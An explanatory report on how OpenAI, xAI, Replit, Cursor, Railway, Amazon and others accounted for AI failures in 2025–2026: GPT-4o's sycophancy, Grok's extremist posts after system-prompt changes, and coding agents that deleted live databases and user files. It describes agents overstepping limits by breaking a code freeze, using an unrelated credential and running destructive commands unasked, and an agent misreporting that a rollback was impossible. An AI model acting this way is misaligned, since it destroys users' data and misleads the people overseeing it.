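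The rollback removed only the sycophancy that the April update, known as HH, had added. The March version that OpenAI restored, known as GG, was sycophantic too, though less conspicuously. Altman himself wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model annoyingly sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman and other executives had also received a run of strange emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had.

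The postmortem's claim that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice in a way OpenAI "didn't see as much even a year ago" looks generous to the company. Such use may have increased, but OpenAI's staff had already argued in 2020 and 2021 over Replika, a companion app built on its technology, whose users often fell in love with their chatbots. In autumn 2024, OpenAI researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though that doesn't show that the chatbot caused them. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

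### What became of the promises

Of OpenAI's promises, outsiders can best check the one to test for sycophancy. The company published scores on a new sycophancy test in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model that succeeded GPT-4o in August 2025. The latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and its slower reasoning model 0.040, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

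OpenAI got these results by scoring responses for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal in training. It noted that changes to the system prompt have a more limited effect than changes in training, which comes close to admitting that the emergency fix of 27 April could not fully solve the problem. The version of GPT-4o that scored worst was also the one OpenAI had left running after the repair. OpenAI took these measurements with its own test, and a model trained to score well on a measure of sycophancy may improve more on that measure than in actual use.

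However, the new testing did not cover emotional reliance when GPT-5 launched in August. OpenAI had said in May that its research on the subject was not yet part of its deployment process. When the company later tested the mid-August version for emotional reliance, 51% of the answers were free of content that its policies forbid. On a test involving delusions, psychosis and mania, 27% were. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports 98% and 93% for a version deployed on 3 October. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the low scores exaggerate how often ordinary users got a bad answer.

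Outside evidence broadly supports the claim that the models improved. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. In August 2026 OpenAI was still running its mental health tests on a new version of GPT-5.6 and published its first tests specifically for users under 18. Progress on sycophancy is harder to track because the safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) has no heading for it, though the company may report it elsewhere or under another name.

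The other promises, from both posts, have fared unevenly:

| Promise | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Block launches over behaviour problems, even when the metrics look good | Hard to check from outside. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. |
| Give testers' impressions more weight | Unknown. Only internal records would show it. |
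| Add an opt-in "alpha" test before launch | Unknown. OpenAI said only that it planned to do this "in some cases". |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their limitations | Partly kept. OpenAI published test results for the October 2025 update, but 24 days after deploying it. |
| Let users choose between personalities | Kept. By January 2026 users could pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth. |
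| Give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction | Unclear. OpenAI has described the aim but not the weights. |

The last two promises conflict. Many users wanted the warmth that had come with the flattery, and OpenAI wanted to keep those users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October 2025 because the safer model was not connecting with people. A memo linked to his message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

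### The model comes back, then goes

OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, but users protested so strongly that the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. In October, Altman told users that some people loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others harm "that they really didn't want".

By November the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Journalists found these people through their conversations with the chatbot, so the count doesn't show how common such crises are or how many would have happened anyway. Families and users were also suing, some over the deaths of minors, and in early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases.

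On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring the model because newer ones now had the qualities people liked in GPT-4o and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It didn't mention sycophancy. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials had given another reason in internal meetings, that the company found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. If they are right, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for safety reasons after having presented it as balanced following the rollback.

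The withdrawal was also incomplete. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the retired models stayed available through the API, which lets other companies build products on them.

### The attorneys general quote the postmortem

On 9 December 2025, a group of attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law in US states and territories, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies* lists 42 signatories and 13 recipients. The letter became public the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*.

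The Attorneys General (2025) used OpenAI's postmortem against the industry. They cited it to explain how too much weight on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can make a model sycophantic, and again to support the statement that developers "admit" such behaviour raises safety concerns, including over mental health and emotional reliance. Their definition of sycophancy also uses OpenAI's phrase about "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions", without a citation. Attributing the admission to developers in general is a stretch, since one company had made it. But the admission was useful to the Attorneys General because it came from the best-known firm on the list, which had explained the mechanism in plain terms.

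The attorneys general asked for 16 commitments by 16 January 2026. Several went well beyond what OpenAI had promised in May. They wanted companies to separate safety decisions from revenue decisions, submit to independent audits, notify users who had been exposed to harmful outputs, and publish the specific changes they made to training after an incident. They also wanted companies to have procedures for recalling a chatbot whose dangerous outputs they could not stop. No agency could order such a recall, so the attorneys general relied on existing laws on defective products, failure to warn and unfair practices. Inside Investigator read the letter as a threat of civil and criminal prosecution.

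The postmortem was a small part of the attorneys general's case, accounting for two of the letter's 48 footnotes. They led with deaths, hospitalisations and sexual conversations with children, and would very likely have written without the postmortem. Still, the letter shows that a detailed bug explanation can give officials material for action. The former government technologists at Georgetown Law had used the postmortem the same way in July, turning it into a list of questions for enforcers, such as who had approved the launch and whether anyone had told users what kind of replies they had been getting.

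No official is known to have cited the postmortem as a reason not to act. It could have persuaded someone considering an inquiry in May 2025 that the matter was closed, but there is no sign of such an inquiry. Seven months later, the attorneys general were asking for changes to how companies train and supervise their models, which the rollback had not addressed.

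## How did xAI explain Grok's extremist posts in 2025?

Elon Musk's company xAI had to explain the behavior of its chatbot Grok three times in 2025, in February, May and July. Each time it blamed the instructions Grok received, whereas OpenAI had traced ChatGPT's flattery to training. xAI attributed the first bad instruction to an employee, the second to an unnamed person who had evaded its review process, and the third to a code update that restored old instructions. All three explanations are technically believable, but they reveal very little about who at xAI was deciding Grok's politics.

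### February: a line to protect Musk and Trump

Musk marketed Grok as free of liberal bias, but within days of Grok 3's release in February 2025, the chatbot was naming him as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, his social network. Users then found a line in its system prompt telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025).

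Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed the edit on 23 February and said an employee had made it "because they thought it would help". He later added that the employee had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to eWeek, he also claimed that the employee had not asked for confirmation, that code reviewers had missed the change, and that Musk was not involved. xAI responded by deleting the line. Babuschkin also cited the prompt's visibility as proof of xAI's openness, though the prompt included an instruction that Grok never display it.

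Anyone could check that the line had been removed, but Grok did not go back to its old answers. The Decoder found that by 13 April both Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name the biggest spreader of misinformation, however the question was worded. xAI said the prompt had not changed. In *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), The Decoder suspected that the company was also using controls outsiders could not see, such as further training. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls.

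### May: "white genocide" in answers about baseball

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organised campaign of killing, in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times HBO had changed its name and another about a baseball player's salary. CNBC got the same kind of reply when it tested Grok, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. When one user asked why, Grok said its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic, according to AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025). That is weak evidence, because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its instructions whether or not the account is true, and Grok gave CNBC the opposite answer.

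The next day xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company admitted that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). It reversed the change and promised three things, which IT-Online reproduces:

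- xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

The technical part of xAI's explanation is easy to believe. A system prompt applies to every conversation, so one added line can affect an answer about baseball as much as one about South Africa. Few other faults would make a chatbot keep returning to one subject.

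But xAI did not say who had made the change or what had happened to that person, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) noted. The company's promise about employees implies that an employee was responsible. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspected Musk. The day before, he had shared a post claiming that rows of white crosses in South Africa marked murdered white farmers. When users asked Grok about it, the bot replied that the crosses commemorated farmers of any race. Gizmodo acknowledged that it had no proof and that workers might have wanted to tilt the bot in their boss's favour. By Babuschkin's account, something like that had happened in February.

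It is also unclear how much the explanation was meant to cover. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on whether six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder thought this might be a side effect of the same edit, which reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives, but said xAI had not clarified whether the two were connected. In July a congressional task force nevertheless treated "unauthorized modification" as the company's excuse for the Holocaust answer. By 21 May Grok was citing mainstream academic sources on both subjects.

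### July: praise of Hitler

On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved" Grok significantly. Over the weekend, the company added a line about politically incorrect claims to Grok's published instructions. On Tuesday 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", and attacked people with Jewish surnames. It also wrote rape fantasies about a named X user and gave advice on breaking into his home. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2025) reprints many of these posts. In several of them, Grok attributed its new behaviour to "Elon's recent tweaks".

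xAI's explanation changed over the next few days. On the night of the posts, the Grok account announced that the company had acted to block hate speech before it appeared on X, and that feedback from users helped it find where "training could be improved". On Wednesday Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which made the people writing to it partly responsible. Late on Friday xAI published its long apology, which blamed the upstream update and cleared the model.

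According to the apology, quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours. It unexpectedly gave the bot "deprecated" instructions, which the developers had retired but left in the code. xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see what changes, and identified three instructions as the cause. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging.

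xAI said that Grok's instructions had reinforced hate speech already present in a thread. When Grok replies on X, it continues text that includes the thread's earlier posts. If an extremist starts the thread and the instructions tell Grok to match his tone, the most likely reply is extremist too, and that reply becomes part of the thread Grok reads next time. This explanation fits many of the posts, but Engadget reports that Grok produced some of its Nazi references without any prompting.

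This time xAI removed the old code, restructured the system around it, and published the new prompt on GitHub. In August its head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, gave the same account in a letter to House members, which the news site Jewish Insider obtained. She called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and said the company had added pre-release tests.

### How well the explanations hold up

The best outside test came from the New York Times and supports xAI's technical claim. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. They supplied the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, so they could see how much the wording changed the answers. Under the mid-May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more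 violent since 2016. Under the 6 July prompt, it answered that the left had been linked to more violent incidents. By 11 July, its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions. A version for businesses that runs without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

A few lines of text can change Grok's politics quickly, as xAI maintained, though Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The test also used ordinary survey questions, which show little about what makes a chatbot praise Hitler. But it casts doubt on the word "bug", because xAI had been rewriting the prompt on purpose, sometimes after Musk complained about a particular answer. In June he had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" for posting that right-wing violence tends to be deadlier, and promised to fix it.

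xAI called the retired line about offending politically correct people an accident, but it closely resembles one that the company had openly added as policy a few days before. The Decoder found that the prompts xAI published after the apology still encouraged politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. According to the Times's chronology, xAI withdrew such wording for a few days and restored it on 15 July. The accounts differ on dates, but in both the wording was back in use within about a week of the posts.

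The 16-hour update that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts began at 11 p.m. on 7 July, so it cannot explain any earlier ones. Stieffatre's *Poland officially asks EU to use DSA to investigate anti-Semitic posts* reports that over the preceding weekend Grok was already spreading the conspiracy theory that Jews secretly control the media. If that is right, the public instruction is the more likely cause of those posts. However, the article also places on the weekend a post that Jewish Insider dates to Tuesday, so its dates may be imprecise. The posts' timestamps would settle the question, but The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that xAI was deleting the offending posts by Tuesday evening.

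The checks xAI promised in May did not prevent the July posts. A rule that someone must review each edit to the prompt may not catch a code change that brings in instructions from elsewhere. Publishing the prompt doesn't help much either if the harmful lines are in another part of the system. The monitoring team should have had a better chance of stopping the posts. xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but it left the faulty code running until mid-afternoon. The task force wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour.

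xAI had begun publishing Grok's prompts, as it promised in May, so journalists and officials could see that the company had told Grok to be politically incorrect just before the outburst. Without the published text, xAI's explanation that an accident in the code caused the posts would have been much harder to challenge. Readers still had to trust that the published prompt was complete and was the one in use.

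Members of the House had asked Musk why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. Lim answered that nobody had altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning, and that the model "remained unaffected throughout". This shows that the trigger lay outside the model, but not that the model was blameless, because a model that writes like a neo-Nazi when told to match its readers' tone must have learned how to do so in training. Other companies' models may well have learned it too, but nobody appears to have published a test that gave them the same three instructions.

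xAI soon had to admit that a prompt was not always enough. Its newer model, Grok 4, had begun searching for Musk's views before answering questions about its own opinions. Asked for its surname, the model searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, according to a company statement quoted by Willison. xAI adjusted the prompt again. This time it added a note, which The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) found in the published text, that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

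### Turkey and the European Union

On 9 July, before xAI had given its full explanation, an Ankara court blocked access to some of Grok's posts. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities objected to insults against President Erdoğan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, so the ruling had little to do with Hitler. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that the ruling covered about 50 posts and that Turkish users could still reach the bot. In September another court order called for a block on Grok's whole X account on grounds of national security and public order, but it had not taken effect when *Turkey blocks access to Grok's X account* (Nazli, 2025) reported it. Turkey had blocked 1.26 million web addresses by the end of 2024, so its authorities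 did not need a new law, and blaming faulty code would probably not have stopped them.

On the same day, Poland's digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, asked the European Commission to investigate Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Grok had also made offensive comments about Polish politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk, according to Reuters' *Poland to report Musk's chatbot Grok to EU for offensive comments* (2025). Gawkowski argued that the harm did not happen "by accident, but by design", and cited the instruction about politically incorrect statements. He also warned that Poland could ban X, according to PAP's *Polish deputy PM outraged by tweets published by Musk's AI model*.

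The Commission confirmed on 10 July that it had received the letter and was in touch with X (Euronews, *EU Commission talking to X about Grok's antisemitic comments*, 2025). The following Monday, after the apology, it called in xAI's representatives for a technical meeting (Kolodny, *Musk's xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok's 'horrific' antisemitic posts*). It apparently did not open a separate investigation into the July posts. It had been investigating X since December 2023 over illegal content and disinformation, so it could add new complaints to that case. On 21 November 2025 a spokesman again told reporters that the Commission was in touch with X, this time about newer output he called "appalling" (Foo, *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok*, 2025). The Commission's order to preserve all internal documents about Grok came in January 2026, when the complaint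 was about sexualised images of women and teenagers (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Commission President criticises X over spread of deepfakes*).

### Congress asks questions

American legislators wrote to Musk and xAI about the posts. Five US states had already written to Musk in August 2024 about election misinformation from Grok. On 11 July 2025 the office of Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, published a letter to Musk that he had led with Tom Suozzi and the Republican Don Bacon. Ten days later 14 senators and two House members sent the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, asking for answers by 11 August. They wrote that the posts revealed "clear and significant gaps" in how xAI reviewed its models before release. They also asked whether xAI planned any version of Grok for which antisemitic comments would count as "a feature rather than a bug".

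Lim's reply seems to have satisfied at least one of the House members, Suozzi. He said he was "encouraged" by such a thorough response, but warned that companies racing to build a successful product had to guard against bigoted output. No other official is on record as coming so close to accepting a bug explanation for Grok. But Suozzi had asked for an explanation, and there is no sign that he had been planning a bill. The passages of Lim's reply that Jewish Insider quoted do not mention the checks promised in May, which the task force had asked about directly. Congress passed no law in response to the posts.

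### The government buys Grok anyway

On 14 July, the Monday after the apology, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each allowed the government to spend up to $200 million. The contracts were for agentic systems to carry out military and administrative work, where a faulty instruction could do more harm than an offensive post.

In response, a group of Jewish House Democrats wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asking whether Musk could change the outputs of the Pentagon's version of Grok on his own, what would prevent unauthorised changes, and whether the department had audited the system (Jewish Insider, *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown*, 2025). These were better questions than most of those sent to xAI, because calling the posts the result of a bug does not explain who controls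 Grok's instructions. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren asked who would be accountable if the programme failed, and cited reports that the Trump administration had added xAI late in the process (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, 2025).

The posts apparently hurt xAI's prospects at the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The Independent, citing Wired, quotes an employee who said that colleagues had questioned the plan to bring in Grok and were told, "we gotta have Grok". FedScoop reported in August that, according to Wired's unnamed sources, a planned partnership collapsed after the July posts. The GSA denied having ruled any company out. Meanwhile, more than 30 advocacy groups urged the White House budget office to keep Grok out of government.

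The setback lasted less than three months. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced that any federal agency could buy Grok for 42 cents under an agreement running until March 2027. After the sexualised images of the following winter, Hegseth again faced questions from Congress, this time from six Democratic senators, about his department's decision to use Grok on its networks.

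## Who was held responsible when coding agents deleted data?

xAI could delete Grok's offensive posts, but a business whose database an AI agent has wiped may not be able to get it back. Between July 2025 and October 2026, developers blamed a series of such losses on coding agents, which write software and run commands for them. Responsibility was also harder to place than in Grok's case, because one deletion could involve the company that trained the model, the maker of the coding tool, the host that stored the data and the customer who had connected them. The vendors that responded usually made real repairs. Most of those repairs limited the damage an agent could do, and some worked only if the customer switched them on.

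### Replit, July 2025

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software trade, tested Replit's coding agent and posted about it online. The Stack (2025) reports that the agent ran on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Lemkin had called a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change, but the agent deleted the live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune.

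When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. "I destroyed months of work in seconds," it wrote. The agent's account is poor evidence of what went on inside the model, for the same reason Grok's remarks about its own instructions were. The Stack describes a quickly made pet project, which doesn't fit "months of work" very well.

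The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, although Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback reversed database changes. He tried to recover the data himself and succeeded. If he had believed the agent and given up, the loss would have been permanent. He told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, and listed several fixes:

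- Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones automatically, "to prevent this categorically".
- It had improved its rollback system.
- It was building staging environments, which are copies of a system where developers try out changes.
- It was working on a planning mode in which users could discuss a project with the agent without letting it touch the code.

The first fix limited the agent to the development copy, so it could not delete live data whatever the model generated. The planning mode would similarly enforce a freeze. Until then, a freeze on Replit had been only a request in the conversation, and the model could still generate a command that broke it. None of the fixes changed the model, which Replit had not trained.

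The Stack put much of the blame on Lemkin. He had not published his exact prompts, so outsiders could not check what he had told the agent, and he had believed what it told him about rollbacks without reading the manual. That criticism is fair to a software executive but less fair to the people companies build these tools for. Fortune explains that "vibe coding" lets users describe what they want without understanding the code, and those users are the least likely to notice when an agent is wrong about a database.

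Lemkin was soon satisfied, and told Fortune that the fixes were "good, important steps on a journey". He had his data back, a promised refund and the chief executive's attention, so he had little reason to sue or complain to a regulator.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes the software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, its founder, Jer Crane, lost the company's live database to an agent in Cursor, a popular AI coding tool. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The next day Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, described what had happened:

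1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that a key did not match what the system expected.
2. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage space that Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, provides for a database.
3. It looked for an API token, a key that lets one program give orders to another, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains.
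4. It sent the token to Railway with a single deletion request, and Railway carried it out at once.

The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept with the volume. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect their cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

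In his post, Crane said he had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again from the old backup, with large gaps. Reports often describe a 30-hour outage instead, including *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database.

According to The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds*, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored the data from separate disaster backups within an hour on Sunday evening, but a three-month gap remained. Railway claims to have recovered everything, and Crane's announcement, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), mentions no gap. The Deep Dive is probably describing the data PocketOS had before Cooper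 restored the rest.

### What Cursor, Railway and Anthropic said

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that could stop commands from destroying a live system. Crane had also written safety rules for the project and paid for the most capable model, so nobody could say he should have used a better one.

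Crane emphasised what he called the agent's written confession, in which it listed the rules it had broken. One of them, as the agent quoted it, forbade destructive "git" commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a program that tracks versions of code, and the request to Railway was not a git command. A human engineer would see that deleting a database is worse than anything the rule mentioned. The rule was only advice to the model, as Crane recognised when he wrote, "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

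Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented publicly when Tom's Hardware and The Deep Dive reported the recovery. Crane recalls an earlier failure, in December 2025, when a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands. A Cursor employee attributed this to "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". That may well have been accurate, because a mode meant to block commands is ordinary software and can have bugs.

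In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that Railway's API had treated the agent's request like any other request with a valid token. He admitted that Railway had been inconsistent, since customers had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made through its website, but deletions through the API were immediate. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups, and Abdelwahab concluded that "this issue can’t happen moving forward".

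The delay would probably protect a volume deleted through the API, provided someone notices within two days. It would not by itself help a customer whose agent connected to the database and erased or altered the records inside it. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's own connection for AI tools, which gives them a fixed list of actions, and says that this makes it impossible "for an agent to go rogue". That is an overstatement, because an agent can still take a permitted action in the wrong place.

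Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that tokens could be limited to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, but that Railway's process for creating a token "didn’t make it obvious which one to pick". Those limits control where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. A token for PocketOS's live environment alone would have covered the web domains, but nothing in Railway's description suggests that it would have prevented the deletion of the live database.

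### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon denied that AI was at all to blame for an outage linked to Kiro, its coding agent. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing unnamed employees, reported that Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage the previous December by deleting and rebuilding the environment it was working on (relayed in Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake*, 2026). Kiro normally needed approval from two people for such changes, but it had inherited wider permissions from its operator, and a configuration error had widened them further.

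Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage had affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. It called the newspaper's claim of a second incident "entirely false" and said it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In a statement to The Decoder (2026), the company called it a coincidence that AI tools were involved and pointed out that users configure what Kiro may do.

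Amazon argued that any developer tool with the same permissions could have done the same damage. The permissions explain why nothing stopped the deletion, but not why Kiro attempted it. An ordinary script with too much access does harm only if somebody has written the harmful command into it. If the newspaper's account is right, nobody had told Kiro to delete the environment.

The user in Amazon's "user error" explanation was an Amazon employee. By blaming that employee's settings, Amazon accepted responsibility as an operator of Kiro but avoided it as the product's maker and seller.

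### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

OpenAI, by contrast, admitted that its model had made a mistake. Users of Codex, its coding agent, began to report lost data within days of the public launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI startup, wrote that the flagship version, Sol, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. A developer, Bruno Lemos, lost a live database. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes another developer, Joey Kudish, who lost some files but had backups. The newspaper cautioned that nobody had reliable evidence yet that the model was at fault.

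Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, soon explained the deletions (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He said they happened most often when users ran Codex in full access mode without its sandbox or automatic reviewer. In those cases the model had tried to change $HOME, the setting programs use to find the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder. It then made what he called "an honest mistake" and deleted the personal folder.

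The mechanism is believable. An agent that creates a temporary folder should delete it afterwards, and if $HOME still points to the real folder at that point, the clean-up deletes the user's documents. But the $HOME error doesn't seem to explain what happened to Lemos's database. According to Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, Sol had run "destructive integration tests" there without being asked. Integration tests check that the parts of a program work together, and destructive ones wipe data in the process. Sottiaux said only that the $HOME error was the most common pattern, which allows for other causes, but he didn't specify them.

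After Shumer's loss, Lemos defended the model and blamed the user's settings, until the same thing happened to him (Mediafax's *OpenAI confirmă că GPT-5.6 a șters fișiere fără autorizare*). Shumer thanked OpenAI for its response, which included a phone call from its president, Greg Brockman.

The $HOME error was a specific fault, but OpenAI had already measured a broader tendency behind it. According to Mediafax, the model's system card reported that in simulated use GPT-5.6 took "severity level 3" actions more often than GPT-5.5. These are actions that users would not expect and would find unacceptable, such as deleting data without approval. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* adds that the new model was slightly less reliable at leaving protected data alone, though OpenAI said that serious failures remained uncommon.

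OpenAI said the deletions should not happen even in full access mode. It changed its documentation to steer users towards safer settings and promised more safeguards and a postmortem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by 20 August OpenAI had changed Codex to verify the target of a deletion command before running it. 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* also lists new instructions and further training. The Renascence and 0dev articles are brief summaries of other people's reporting. If they are right, OpenAI treated the deletions as both a bug and a learned behaviour, which fits the evidence better than either explanation alone.

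### Google's agents and a lost television season

Days after the Replit incident, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, to reorganise some folders on a Windows computer. Its command to create a folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. When Windows is told to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist, it renames the file instead, so each file the agent moved overwrote the one before. In late 2025, a user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a project's cache, and it wiped the user's entire drive. The user had turned on a mode that let it run commands without asking. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* lists the case among its precedents. Google said it was investigating.

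The precedents came up again in October 2026, when the finished edit of a Swedish reality show, The Challenge Sverige, disappeared. The newspaper Aftonbladet's sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the season. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* follows the replies of the broadcaster, TV4, over the course of the story:

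- A spokesman for the show said that a technical fault had made the edited material disappear.
- TV4 said that it knew nothing of an AI agent, and Mastiff's chief executive declined to comment.
- TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, said that it was not a matter of an AI agent acting on its own. The main problem was that Mastiff's backups had failed.
- TV4 announced that its investigation had found a "human factor" at Mastiff, "and not AI".

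These statements do not quite contradict one another, because an employee who gave an agent too much access would count as a human factor, as would one who deleted the files by hand. In *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, Digital Trends read Lindqvist as not ruling out AI entirely. TV4 has published no details of its investigation, so the cause remains disputed. Editors still had the raw footage but had to start again, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

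In this case the companies wanted to avoid naming AI as the cause, because readers would ask who gave the agent access to the server. "Human factor" makes them think of a careless employee instead.

### Which fix addressed which cause?

Five things have to go wrong together for a coding agent to destroy data: the model generates a harmful command, the coding tool lets it through, the agent's credentials give it access to the data, nobody stops it in time, and the backups fail or are missing. The companies' repairs address some of these causes more than others.

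| Cause | Replit | PocketOS | Amazon's Kiro | GPT-5.6 in Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's choice of action | None announced | None announced | None; Amazon denied that AI was the cause | New instructions and further training, reportedly |
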